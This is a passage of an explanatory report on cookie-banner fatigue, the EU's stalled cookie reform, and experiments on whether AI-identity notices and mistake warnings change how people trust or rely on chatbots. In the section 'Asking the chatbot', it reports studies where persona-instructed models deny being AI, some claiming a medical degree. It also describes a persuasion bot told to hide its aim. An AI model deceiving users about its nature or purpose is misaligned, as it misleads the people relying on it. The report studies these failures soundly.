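Banner blindness is a form of habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps appearing without consequence. Cookie banners seem likely to cause it because they look much alike from site to site, a click removes them, and nothing obvious happens afterwards whichever button a person presses. People can learn to click them away without ever reading the text.

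Surveys fit this account. Of the 61 people who told Utz and colleagues why they had clicked on the banner, 44 said it distracted them from the website and 13 said they clicked out of habit. Of the 49 who had not clicked, 20 had not noticed it. Only 110 people answered the survey, so these shares are rough. Bećirović and colleagues cite an industry study from 2023 in which 68% of users ignored or closed the banner and 0.4% opened the detailed settings.

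None of this proves that repetition is the cause, because people might ignore even the first banner they see. To test repetition, Farronato and colleagues varied how often people saw banners, showing half of their participants one at most every 10 minutes and the other half at most every 60 minutes. The first group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the second on 30%. Both groups accepted, rejected and closed banners at about the same rates, and the results were precise enough to rule out a difference of much more than 7 percentage points.

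The share of banners that participants closed rose by about two percentage points a day during the week. The researchers warn against calling this fatigue, since people probably lost interest in the study. A week is also short compared with the years of banners some participants had already seen. The experiment doesn't show whether banners wear people out over months, but it provides no evidence that seeing a few more or fewer in a week makes much difference.

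People's reason for visiting a site mattered more. The same participants closed 8% of baseline banners on sites the researchers sent them to and 22% when browsing for their own purposes. A patient also opens the clinic's chatbot for her own purposes, so she may ignore a notice there that she would read carefully in a laboratory.

### Where the EU's cookie reform stands

Cookie banners take up people's time even when ignored. Participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on a baseline banner during ordinary browsing and visited about 53 different websites a week. If every site showed a banner, they would take about six and a half minutes a week, or between five and six hours a year. In Farronato and colleagues' model, a single browser setting for all websites would be worth $3.70 a week more to the average user than the best possible banner. That figure depends on valuing people's time at roughly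 what they earn. Most of the gain comes from not having to answer the same question again.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. One article, 88b, concerned a signal that would carry people's cookie preferences to websites. Dachwitz (2026) writes in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* that it could have freed Europeans from banners. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, removed the article in June 2026 after heavy lobbying. Rijo reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* that nineteen organisations have since asked for its return.

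The EU Council agreed its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October. Under its text, a website would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, and some cookies would no longer need consent, including those that limit how often a person sees the same advertisement (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Browsers would have no new duties.

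None of this is law yet, so the rules that produced the banners remain in force. The European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), and only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October.

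### Where the comparison with AI notices stops

Unlike cookie banners, most AI notices don't ask for a decision. A patient who reads "You are chatting with an AI" has nothing to accept or reject. If the notice affects her, it will be later, when she decides whether to believe an answer or phone reception. The number of people who click "Accept" on a banner is therefore no evidence of how many patients would double-check what a chatbot told them about a dental crown.

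The incentives differ too. Many websites earn money from tracking, so they have a reason to make refusal difficult. The clinic earns nothing when a patient overlooks its AI notice, although it saves staff time when she doesn't phone.

The findings about attention are more likely to apply to AI notices, because they don't depend on users having a choice. A line at the top of a chat window may get as little attention as the bar at the top of the German shop's pages, and a link to more information may add as little. Only tests of AI notices could confirm this.

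A clinic could also make its notice more like a cookie banner by requiring patients to click "I understand that this chatbot can make mistakes" before they type. Nearly all of them would probably click, since they came to ask a question, and the clinic would learn only that they wanted to reach the chat.

A button marked "Ask reception instead" would give patients a real choice, but the evidence on hidden buttons would apply to it. If the clinic put the button in a menu, fewer patients would use it, and the low number would not show that they trusted the chatbot.

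## Does being told that a chatbot is an AI change what people think or do?

Telling a dental patient that a chatbot is an AI could affect her in three ways. She may learn that software is answering her, trust it less, or get better at judging which of its answers to trust. Researchers do not always distinguish these effects. Only the third would lead her to phone reception to check an answer about a crown but not one about Saturday's opening hours.

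### A chatbot that argues for a policy

The most direct test dates from the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that tried to persuade them to support a policy. Each participant got one of 60 policies at random, rated it from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with the chatbot and then rated the policy again. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model and was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal its aim.

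The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw a plain chat window. Another first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a sentence saying that their partner was a chatbot, not a person. They had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and banners above and below the messages repeated the point during the chat. The third group saw the same card with the addition of a highlighted box stating that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", the position it would argue for, and the start of its instructions, including the order to hide its purpose.

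| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy | Estimated difference from no notice |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points | |
| AI-identity notice | 13.1 points | +0.1 (90% interval −2.0 to +2.1) |
| AI-identity notice plus purpose and instructions | 6.3 points | −6.8 (95% interval −9.2 to −4.4) |

The last column comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between the policies, so it does not exactly match the raw shifts.

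A study may find no difference because it is too small to detect one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore decided in advance that an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be negligible, and their test ruled out anything larger. Their results are still consistent with the identity notice having reduced the chatbot's influence by about two points, or 16%. The notice also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

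Of the participants who saw the identity notice, 97.8% remembered it, but they learned very little from it. In every group, including the one with no notice, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had been talking with an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the no-notice group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

The fuller notice did change how people took the conversation. They were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, argued back more in their heads, and rated the chatbot about five points colder. We can't tell whether they judged its arguments better, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far opinions moved, and someone whose opinion moved less may have dismissed sound evidence along with the spin. They also chose policies on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive, and participants had to stay for two rounds, whereas people outside an experiment can close the window as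 soon as they read that a bot is meant to persuade them.

A booking chatbot has no such agenda unless the clinic has instructed it, for example, to bring up tooth whitening in every conversation. Patients would then have some use for a notice explaining the chatbot's purpose, but a notice that it is an AI would not give them that information.

### When the label is news

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the identity notice failed because people already knew what they were talking to, but that can't be the whole explanation. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, used written messages, whose author is much harder to guess. In 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans a short AI-written text about one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. Some participants were told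 that an expert AI model wrote the text, some that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about the author.

Without a label, 39% of participants thought a person had written the text, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, 94.6% believed an AI had written it. Many people therefore learned something from the label, but it had no detectable effect on their opinions. The texts moved views by 9.74 points on average, and the effect of the AI label, compared with no label, was 0.11 points (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). The groups also did not differ significantly in how accurate they thought the text was or whether they would share it. Older participants, however, responded about three points worse to the AI label than to the human one.

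The label described the model as an expert, and a plainer label might have had a different effect. The researchers had also corrected the factual errors in the texts by hand. This was sensible for their purposes, but it left no false claims for an alert reader to catch, so any scepticism the label caused would have been about accurate information.

Labels on pictures and video may work similarly. In *From AI labels to trust*, a study from October 2026, viewers found AI-generated videos less authentic when they were labelled, but the label had no direct effect on how much viewers trusted the videos or whether they intended to share them.

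### What disclosure costs on the telephone

Since well before ChatGPT, businesses have worried about telling customers that a chatbot is an AI, largely because of one experiment. In *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received sales calls from either chatbots or human staff. Customers who did not know they were talking to a chatbot bought as often as those who spoke to proficient salespeople, and four times as often as those who spoke to inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

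Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The researchers attributed this to prejudice against machines, since the same software sold well when customers didn't know it was a chatbot. But sales measure competence from the company's point of view. Some of the customers who hung up may have been better off without the product, and the purchase figures don't show how many.

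The fall was smaller among customers with experience of AI, which suggests that it might shrink as chatbots become familiar. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a newer experiment, in which a voice chatbot called 11,000 drivers for YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches lorry drivers with loads. Saying at the start that the caller was a chatbot made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. That is much less than 80%, but responding to an offer of work is a different decision from buying a financial product. The paper has a 2022 manuscript number, so the calls may be older than today's chatbots.

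Xu and colleagues then added interjections and filler words to the chatbot's speech. Drivers responded more often, talked for longer and were more inclined to take the order, even when the chatbot disclosed that it was an AI. They still knew they were talking to software, but they reacted less to it. A company can therefore meet the duty to disclose and still win back much of the lost business by making the voice sound more human.

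Companies are now running similar tests with language models. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) describes a registered field experiment in which an AI agent phones people to arrange appointments for a large technology company. Some of the people called also hear a sentence justifying the use of AI. This would be more relevant to a clinic considering an AI telephone receptionist than sales calls from 2019.

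MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, a trade-press report, describes research in which AI labels on advertisements lowered click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points, because people saw the advertisements as low-effort and assumed the product was poor too. The effect was stronger for handmade goods. A clinic that had to label its AI-made whitening picture might reasonably fear a similar effect.

### Trust in whoever used the AI

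A customer's trust in a chatbot is different from her trust in the business that chose it. Martin Reimann and Oliver Schilke of the University of Arizona studied trust in the people and businesses that use AI, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Writing for the university in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, Ober (2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more gently, for example by saying that AI was used only for proofreading or that a human had checked the output.

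*The transparency dilemma*, the paper on these experiments, argues that people see AI use as less legitimate, a departure from how the work ought to be done. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. It also held whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a law requiring every clinic to disclose would not necessarily remove it.

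Other research has not found the penalty. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* describes two experiments in which participants played for money and mostly did not trust their partners less after learning that AI had helped write the partners' messages. Its proposed explanation is that many people now assume others use AI, so a disclosure confirms what they expected. But Schilke and Reimann found a penalty even when people already knew about the AI, and it isn't clear why the results conflict.

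People who trust a source less don't always treat its advice differently. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people thought a source was less competent when they knew it was an AI, but rated its advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

Disclosure can also lower people's opinion of the advice itself. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants compared advice on moral dilemmas from AI and from people. They preferred the AI's advice in 53.7% of dilemmas when they did not know its source and in 47% when they did, although the advice was the same. Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested public health messages on 1,500 people and found that an up-front AI disclosure made the messages less credible and that readers remembered 17%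 less of them. The disclosure did protect the credibility of the institution behind the messages. A hospital that cares about its reputation would want that, but its patients would remember less of an accurate leaflet.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better in every respect, so there was a correct choice. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants learned that a bank with an interest in the outcome had provided it.

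This is hard to reconcile with the British experiment, where a notice about the chatbot's purpose halved its influence. The difference may be that the British participants read the bot's actual instructions, whereas people already expect a bank to have its own interests. Or perhaps people resist more on politics than on index funds. In either case, customers can know whose chatbot they are using and still take its advice and choose the wrong fund.

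### One line or a paragraph

If a one-line notice changes so little, a firm might write a longer one. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested both lengths on news readers. Their 3 × 2 × 2 design varied the notice (none, one line or a paragraph), the type of news (politics or lifestyle) and the AI's involvement (light editing or substantial writing). The paragraph described which steps the AI had handled, said that a human had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

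The researchers recruited 40 people around a research campus. They dropped six who said in interviews that they had not noticed or read the notice in at least one session, although the instructions had told them to. The remaining 34 all began with a session without notices. Then 16 read articles with one-line notices and 18 read articles with paragraph-long notices. After each article, readers could spend a token to see its source.

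| | No notice | One line | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Sessions after which readers would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

A one-line AI notice did not change readers' trust. A paragraph-long notice lowered it, though significantly only for lifestyle articles, and readers were less willing to subscribe, most clearly when AI had written much of the text. Yet 22 of the 34 readers said they preferred the longer notice because it seemed more open.

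Source-checking is the closest measure here to better judgement, and it rose with both kinds of notice. However, the session without notices always came first. Readers believed that their tokens for checking sources were limited, so some may have saved them for later, and eight said they had spent one because they had reached the last article. More people mentioned interest in the topic than trust as a reason for checking. The experiment had only 34 readers, so the result is worth testing in a larger one. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review from May 2026, found only ten studies of disclosure in journalism, few of which isolate the effect of the notice itself.

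*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) draws a less reassuring conclusion from the same experiment. After a one-line label, readers know that AI played some part but not what part, and they may spend effort scanning the text for signs of AI. A long notice that everyone scrolls past could act as a dark pattern, because its mere presence makes the publisher look open.

### Why a small firm might keep quiet

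A business that discloses loses some trust for certain. One that stays silent loses trust only if somebody finds out, but then it loses more, since Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by a third party was worse than owning up. Let *D* be the trust lost by disclosing, *E* the trust lost through exposure and *q* the chance of exposure. Silence costs *q* × *E* on average, so it is the cheaper choice whenever

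*q* < *D* ÷ *E*.

If *D* is the graphic designers' 20% and exposure causes a 30% loss (an invented figure), silence has the smaller expected loss unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. A clinic that drafts its newsletter with AI probably runs a much smaller risk, so it has a reason to keep quiet where the law allows it. In an essay on a University of Arizona website, Schilke and Reimann write that nobody yet knows whether the penalty for disclosure will fade as AI becomes more common.

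In a chat window, however, a clinic would gain almost nothing by hiding the AI, because almost everyone in the British experiment recognised the chatbot without being told. The identity notice also did not make the chatbot seem less warm. The temptation to hide the AI is stronger on the telephone, where a good synthetic voice can pass for a receptionist and where disclosure led to real losses in the sales experiments.

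The more informative notices also hurt the sender. People who read the British chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stiffer penalties for it, each by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The identity notice alone brought no such backlash. News readers who saw the paragraph subscribed less, while those who saw the single line behaved much like those who saw no notice. A small firm that wants to comply without losing customers will therefore post the one line and put anything more specific behind a link that almost nobody opens. This needn't be dishonest, since the line is true, comes from the vendor and meets the chatbot rule.

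### Who is speaking?

The notice "You are chatting with an AI" leaves out whose AI it is. A dental clinic's chatbot involves the clinic, a software company and the developer of the language model, but the patient sees only one chat window.

In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people start booking a New York hotel through Google's Gemini, which used Google's own hotel search, and through ChatGPT, which used an extension from the travel company Expedia. The researchers stopped them just before the booking went through and asked them to draw where their information had gone.

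The drawings fell into four types, according to the role people gave the chatbot. In one, which the researchers call "Representation", the chatbot stood for its parent company. Drawings of the ChatGPT arrangement were simpler and more alike than those of the Gemini one, and people trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more and worried about it less. This is odd, because people generally trust a company they deal with directly more than an outside one, and the ChatGPT booking involved an outside company.

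The interviews were about personal data and two famous products, so they are only suggestive evidence about a chatbot on a dentist's website. But a patient with the "Representation" picture could easily take the chatbot's answer about her crown as the clinic's own word, when a model nobody at the clinic has seen wrote it from a document the receptionist uploaded last spring. She knows the chatbot is an AI, but not who, if anyone, checked its answer.

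### Asking the chatbot

A patient who is unsure whether they are talking to an AI can ask it, and under the European Commission's guidelines it should answer honestly. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should build this answer into the model, because a deployer can omit an on-screen notice and a phone call has nowhere to display one. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how six models respond to 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 sets of instructions like those a deployer might write.

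When the instructions described a helpful assistant, most of the models identified themselves as AI almost every time, though Hume's EVI, a voice model, did so much less often. Telling the models to play a simple character, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, brought the rate below 50% for most of them. Telling them never to admit to being an AI brought it below 1.5% for all six models in text conversations. Adding a sentence that required disclosure raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%. Current rates may differ because several of these models now have successors, and the researchers asked only one question per conversation, always in English.

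A clinic is more likely to hide that its chatbot is an AI by accident, by giving it a name and a bit of history, than deliberately, by forbidding it to identify itself. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open-weight models indirect questions, such as how they had acquired their knowledge. With no role, or the role of an AI assistant, the models revealed that they were AI in at least 99.8% of replies. In professional roles they did so in 36.2%, and as a small business owner in 34.3%. Some models playing a neurosurgeon claimed a medical degree and years in the operating theatre.

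The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions, the rate rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general order to put honesty first raised it only to 26.2%, and describing the role as roleplay lowered it to 12.4%. The added sentence helped some models greatly but made others slightly worse, so nobody can assume it works without testing it.

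If the clinic calls its chatbot Molly and describes it as a receptionist with ten years' experience, the clinic should check how the chatbot answers when a patient asks whether Molly is real. The human receptionist can add a few such questions to her hundred, including indirect ones like "How long have you worked here?"

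## Do warnings that AI can make mistakes change how far people rely on it?

OpenAI displays this warning under ChatGPT's text box: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The dental clinic could put a similar warning under its own chatbot in a minute. Unlike an identity notice, it would at least mention possible mistakes and the need to check.

### Doubting, checking and relying

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the research on whether people notice when a chatbot gives them false information. It separates three things that earlier studies often treated as one. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification means checking it against another source, successfully or not. Reliance means letting the answer affect a decision.

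Suppose the chatbot tells the patient that her plan pays 80% of the price of a crown, when it pays 50%. She is sceptical if it occurs to her that the figure might be wrong. She tries to verify it if she opens her plan's booklet, and she succeeds if she finds the line on crowns. If she reads the line on fillings by mistake, she may be reassured. She relies on the answer if she books the crown because of it. She might doubt the figure and book anyway because her tooth hurts, or she might ignore the chatbot because she dislikes chatbots, without learning whether it was right.

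Of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' main table, all examine reliance, six also examine verification, two examine scepticism, and none examines all three. When a warning fails to change people's decisions, researchers therefore usually cannot tell whether people never doubted the answer, doubted it but didn't check, or checked but missed the error. A clinic would need to know which happened, because a warning in larger print might help patients who never doubted the answer, but patients who checked and read the wrong line of the booklet need a clearer booklet.

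In the review, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures covered, though they are among the easiest for an organisation to adopt. Targeted information about where a system fails looks more promising, but few studies have tested it.

Evidence on chatbots that speak for an organisation is also scarce. Most of the studies used general assistants, search tools or quizzes, whereas patients may take the clinic's chatbot to speak for the clinic. Blanchard and colleagues add that an organisation that posts a warning often also promotes its AI as reliable, which can suppress the doubt the warning should raise.

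### Medical students and a second opinion

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested OpenAI's own wording of the warning in a randomised trial. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short case descriptions, each with two possible diagnoses. After students chose a diagnosis, they saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, explaining why the other one was correct, and could then switch. Students in one of the trial's two arms saw the warning prominently displayed with this feedback.

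Students switched in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Starting from 15.3%, that interval corresponds to switching rates of roughly 8% to 32% with the warning, so the trial cannot rule out that the warning halved or doubled how often students took the advice.

These students also took little advice from the AI. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's own answer and 1 means adopting the adviser's, they averaged 0.15, half the usual figure of 0.30 in earlier research on advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility with the students was already so low that a warning could do little to reduce it. A fourth-year medical student who has just chosen a diagnosis already has an opinion. The dental patient probably has no opinion about what her plan pays for crowns,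 so she may rely on the chatbot much more, which would leave more room for a warning to reduce her reliance.

The trial also cannot show whether the warning improved anyone's judgement. The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so switching was neither clearly right nor wrong. The warning may have changed how some students thought. Among students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, against 51% of the others, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

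### The same ratio with less reliance

To find out whether a warning improves judgement, researchers have to give people both good and bad advice and record how often they follow each. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, summarise the result with an appropriate reliance ratio:

ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often, as they would if they could not tell the two apart. A higher ratio means they are better at telling good advice from bad.

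Suppose people follow 60% of good advice and 40% of bad advice, a ratio of 1.5. After a warning, they follow 45% of good advice and 30% of bad advice, and the ratio is still 1.5. The warning has cut their reliance on both by a quarter, and they are no better at telling good advice from bad. A researcher who measured only reliance on bad advice would miss this and report a success.

The warning's effect on patients depends on how often the chatbot is right. In the receptionist's imagined test, the chatbot got 15% of questions on prices and insurance wrong, so out of 400 such questions it would answer 340 correctly and 60 incorrectly. Without a warning, patients would follow 204 of the correct answers and 24 of the incorrect ones. With it, they would follow 153 and 18. The warning would stop six patients from acting on a wrong answer but lead 51 more to reject a right one. The clinic may accept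 this to prevent six unexpected bills if those 51 patients phone reception, but it may not if some of them put off treatment that their plan would have covered.

The ratio can also be misleading. People who follow 10% of good advice and 2% of bad advice score 5, which looks excellent even though they don't follow 90% of the good advice. The ratio is best read alongside the two rates used to calculate it.

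### The disclaimer that did best

Bo, Wan and Anderson recruited 400 American adults online. Each answered two difficult logic questions adapted from the law-school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas were in one photographed jar and how many jellybeans were in another. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. They earned a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers chose the advice at random, so about half of it was wrong on the logic questions.

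A control group saw the plain advice. A second group saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had generated with less certainty, and for a fourth they reworded the advice to imply the answer without stating it. The table shows the results for the logic questions, leaving out cases in which the participant already agreed with the advice.

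| Version of the advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The disclaimer was the only change that raised the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). The other two changes led people to reject more bad advice, but apparently more good advice too. The disclaimer also took hardly any extra time to read. Among participants who followed the advice, those who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence when the advice was bad than when it was good. No other group showed this pattern on the logic questions.

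In the jar task, no version of the advice clearly improved the ratio. People could move their estimates part of the way towards the advice, so the researchers used three definitions of following it, from any movement at all to almost complete adoption. With the disclaimer, the ratio rose from 1.07 to 1.17 on the loosest definition and from 1.45 to 1.91 on the strictest. Both changes were in the right direction, but chance could easily explain them.

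The success on the logic questions is also less certain than it looks in the table, because it is based on only two questions. With three changes to the advice and two kinds of task, there were at least six ratios to compare with the control group's. If none of the changes had any effect, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one of six independent comparisons came out significant. The disclaimer also did not significantly raise the share of questions that people finally got right.

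The laboratory also differed from a clinic's website in ways that could make a warning more or less effective. Participants had to answer for themselves before seeing the advice, which probably made them more critical of it. The disclaimer was part of the reply they were already reading, not a grey line at the bottom of the window. But the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources, so a participant who wanted to "verify" the advice could only think again. That might help with a logic puzzle, but it would not reveal the terms of an insurance plan.

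The disclaimer in this experiment changed behaviour on the logic questions but did not significantly lower participants' ratings of how accurate the advice seemed. Blanchard and colleagues cite the experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but these results make that reading doubtful.

### Spotting false answers

The best evidence for warnings comes from Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They showed 419 Americans 18 questions with answers written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Six answers were true, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained obvious ones. In one obvious case, the model changed the colour white to "a brilliant shade of neon green" and added a secret kept by space agencies. About half of the participants saw a tag with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information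 about people, places, or facts." Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, and a false answer counted as detected if they rated it 1 or 2.

| Type of answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Detected, no warning | Detected, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | | |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

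The warning lowered people's ratings of the false answers but did not change their ratings of the true ones. A good warning should do this, and the result is evidence against the concern that general warnings only make people suspicious of everything.

However, the researchers asked participants how accurate every answer was, a question that patients using a chat window have no reason to ask themselves. Blanchard and colleagues note that people in ordinary conversation seldom consider whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. Two-thirds of the answers were false, far more than any clinic would tolerate, and participants could catch some of them with common sense, but a patient cannot use common sense to work out whether her plan pays 50% or 80%. Even with the warning, participants failed to detect about two-thirds of the subtle fabrications.

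The warning also had little effect on what participants did with the answers. With the warning, they clicked "dislike" on false answers more often, but they were no less likely to "like" or share them.

### A warning in a real course

*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a field test. The researchers gave students in a Canadian university's database course a chatbot tutor, running on OpenAI's GPT-4, for a bonus-mark assignment that 199 of the 219 enrolled students completed. For about half of the students, they instructed the tutor to end each reply with a reminder of its limitations and a request to check the answer.

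The tutor did poorly on the question that the researchers analysed most closely. Students answered it alone, consulted the tutor and could then revise their answers. Their scores fell by an average of 0.10 on this one-mark question, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 marks and the others lost 0.14 (p = 0.06). Bo, Kumar and colleagues conclude that disclaimers improved performance, which is slightly stronger than this result supports.

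The tutor mostly misled students on this question, so anything that made them ignore it would have looked like an improvement. The experiment cannot show whether the warned students would also have ignored a good answer. The warned students wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words versus 22, and the researchers suggest the reminders may have led them to explain their questions more fully.

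Several students also said they trusted the tutor because their instructor did. One said they would not trust its output unless the professor guaranteed it, and another wanted any mistakes to count against the tutor "and not on me". None of them mentioned the reminders. People may take the same view of other chatbots that an organisation has approved, such as one their dentist provides.

### Trusting AI less and believing it anyway

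A warning might make people more suspicious of AI in general without changing what they think of the answer in front of them. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. They had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. In their first experiment, 603 Americans read either this article or, as a control, a harmless one about a radio host. They then rated how much they agreed with statements about the theory and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

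One group saw OpenAI's warning after the misleading article. Their ratings on both scales were about the same as those of people who read the article without the warning. For the statements about economics, the data were almost six times more likely if the warning had no effect than if it had one. For trust in AI, the evidence against an effect was much weaker.

Another group first read a 174-word explanation of why AI can be biased or make things up. This lowered their trust in AI, but the article influenced their views on economics just as much. Spearing and colleagues suggest that these readers may not have known enough economics to find the flaws. A patient could also believe that chatbots are unreliable and still accept what this one told her about crowns, because she has no other figure in mind.

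In a second experiment, with 620 people, a 77-word correction after the article did reduce its influence. The correction included fact-checkers' finding that some of the arguments were misleading and a summary of the main criticisms of the theory. People who read both the correction and a longer explanation about AI had views statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never seen the misleading claims. A clinic could not use this method for its chatbot's answers, because it would have to know which answer was wrong, and then it could correct the answer itself.

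Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, in *AI talking science*, found a similarly weak effect in Germany. In October 2023, they showed 508 adults a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first read a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality. The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It slightly lowered their ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but the drop was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. People's existing attitudes to chatbots made a far larger difference.

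Fifty-five percent of participants failed a question about whether they had been told about the chatbot's data sources. Excluding them did not change the result, so inattention cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that the warning was too generic. But everything the chatbot told people was correct, so the warning did no harm by leaving their trust in the information unchanged, and the experiment could not test whether warned readers would reject a false answer. It also measured people's opinions of the chatbot, not their decisions.

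*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) does not establish its claim that warnings can backfire because readers take them as a sign of honesty. The claim rests on a few written comments, such as one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. The study's 52 participants, most with a master's degree, gave 378 ratings of short texts. Moving the disclaimer or printing it in bold made no significant difference to how much they thought it had influenced them. That measure is suspect, since people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, nearly as high as the 3.40 for the bold one.

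### Checking with the chatbot itself

A warning may also prompt people to check in a way that doesn't help. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested a warning on 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised algebra with software in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. Some saw a pop-up, shown three times, warning that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others saw a pop-up that only asked them to read his messages carefully, which makes this a strict comparison.

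The warned pupils asked for more hints than the others, 1.09 per step against 0.75 (p = 0.02), but made about as many errors and took about as long. The researchers think the warning may have made pupils more reflective or more aware of their own uncertainty. The extra hints came from Maddox, the source the pupils had just been warned about. Asking him again did no harm because the researchers had written his hints in advance and they were always correct. A patient who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" about her crown could get a wrong answer.

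In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but many still relied on the chatbot. Those who trusted it most were keen to question it further but not to open outside sources, so they were checking its answers against more of its own answers. Even those who trusted it little compared other sources with the chatbot's answer, which they had read first. People who check may therefore become more confident in a wrong answer, and researchers who counted only whether people had checked would record the warning as a success.

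This is a reason for the clinic to tell patients where to check. If the notice only says "Check important info", the patient has to choose a source, and the nearest one is the chat window she is already using. If it says "Please phone reception", she would reach someone who can look at her plan.

### A warning seen thousands of times

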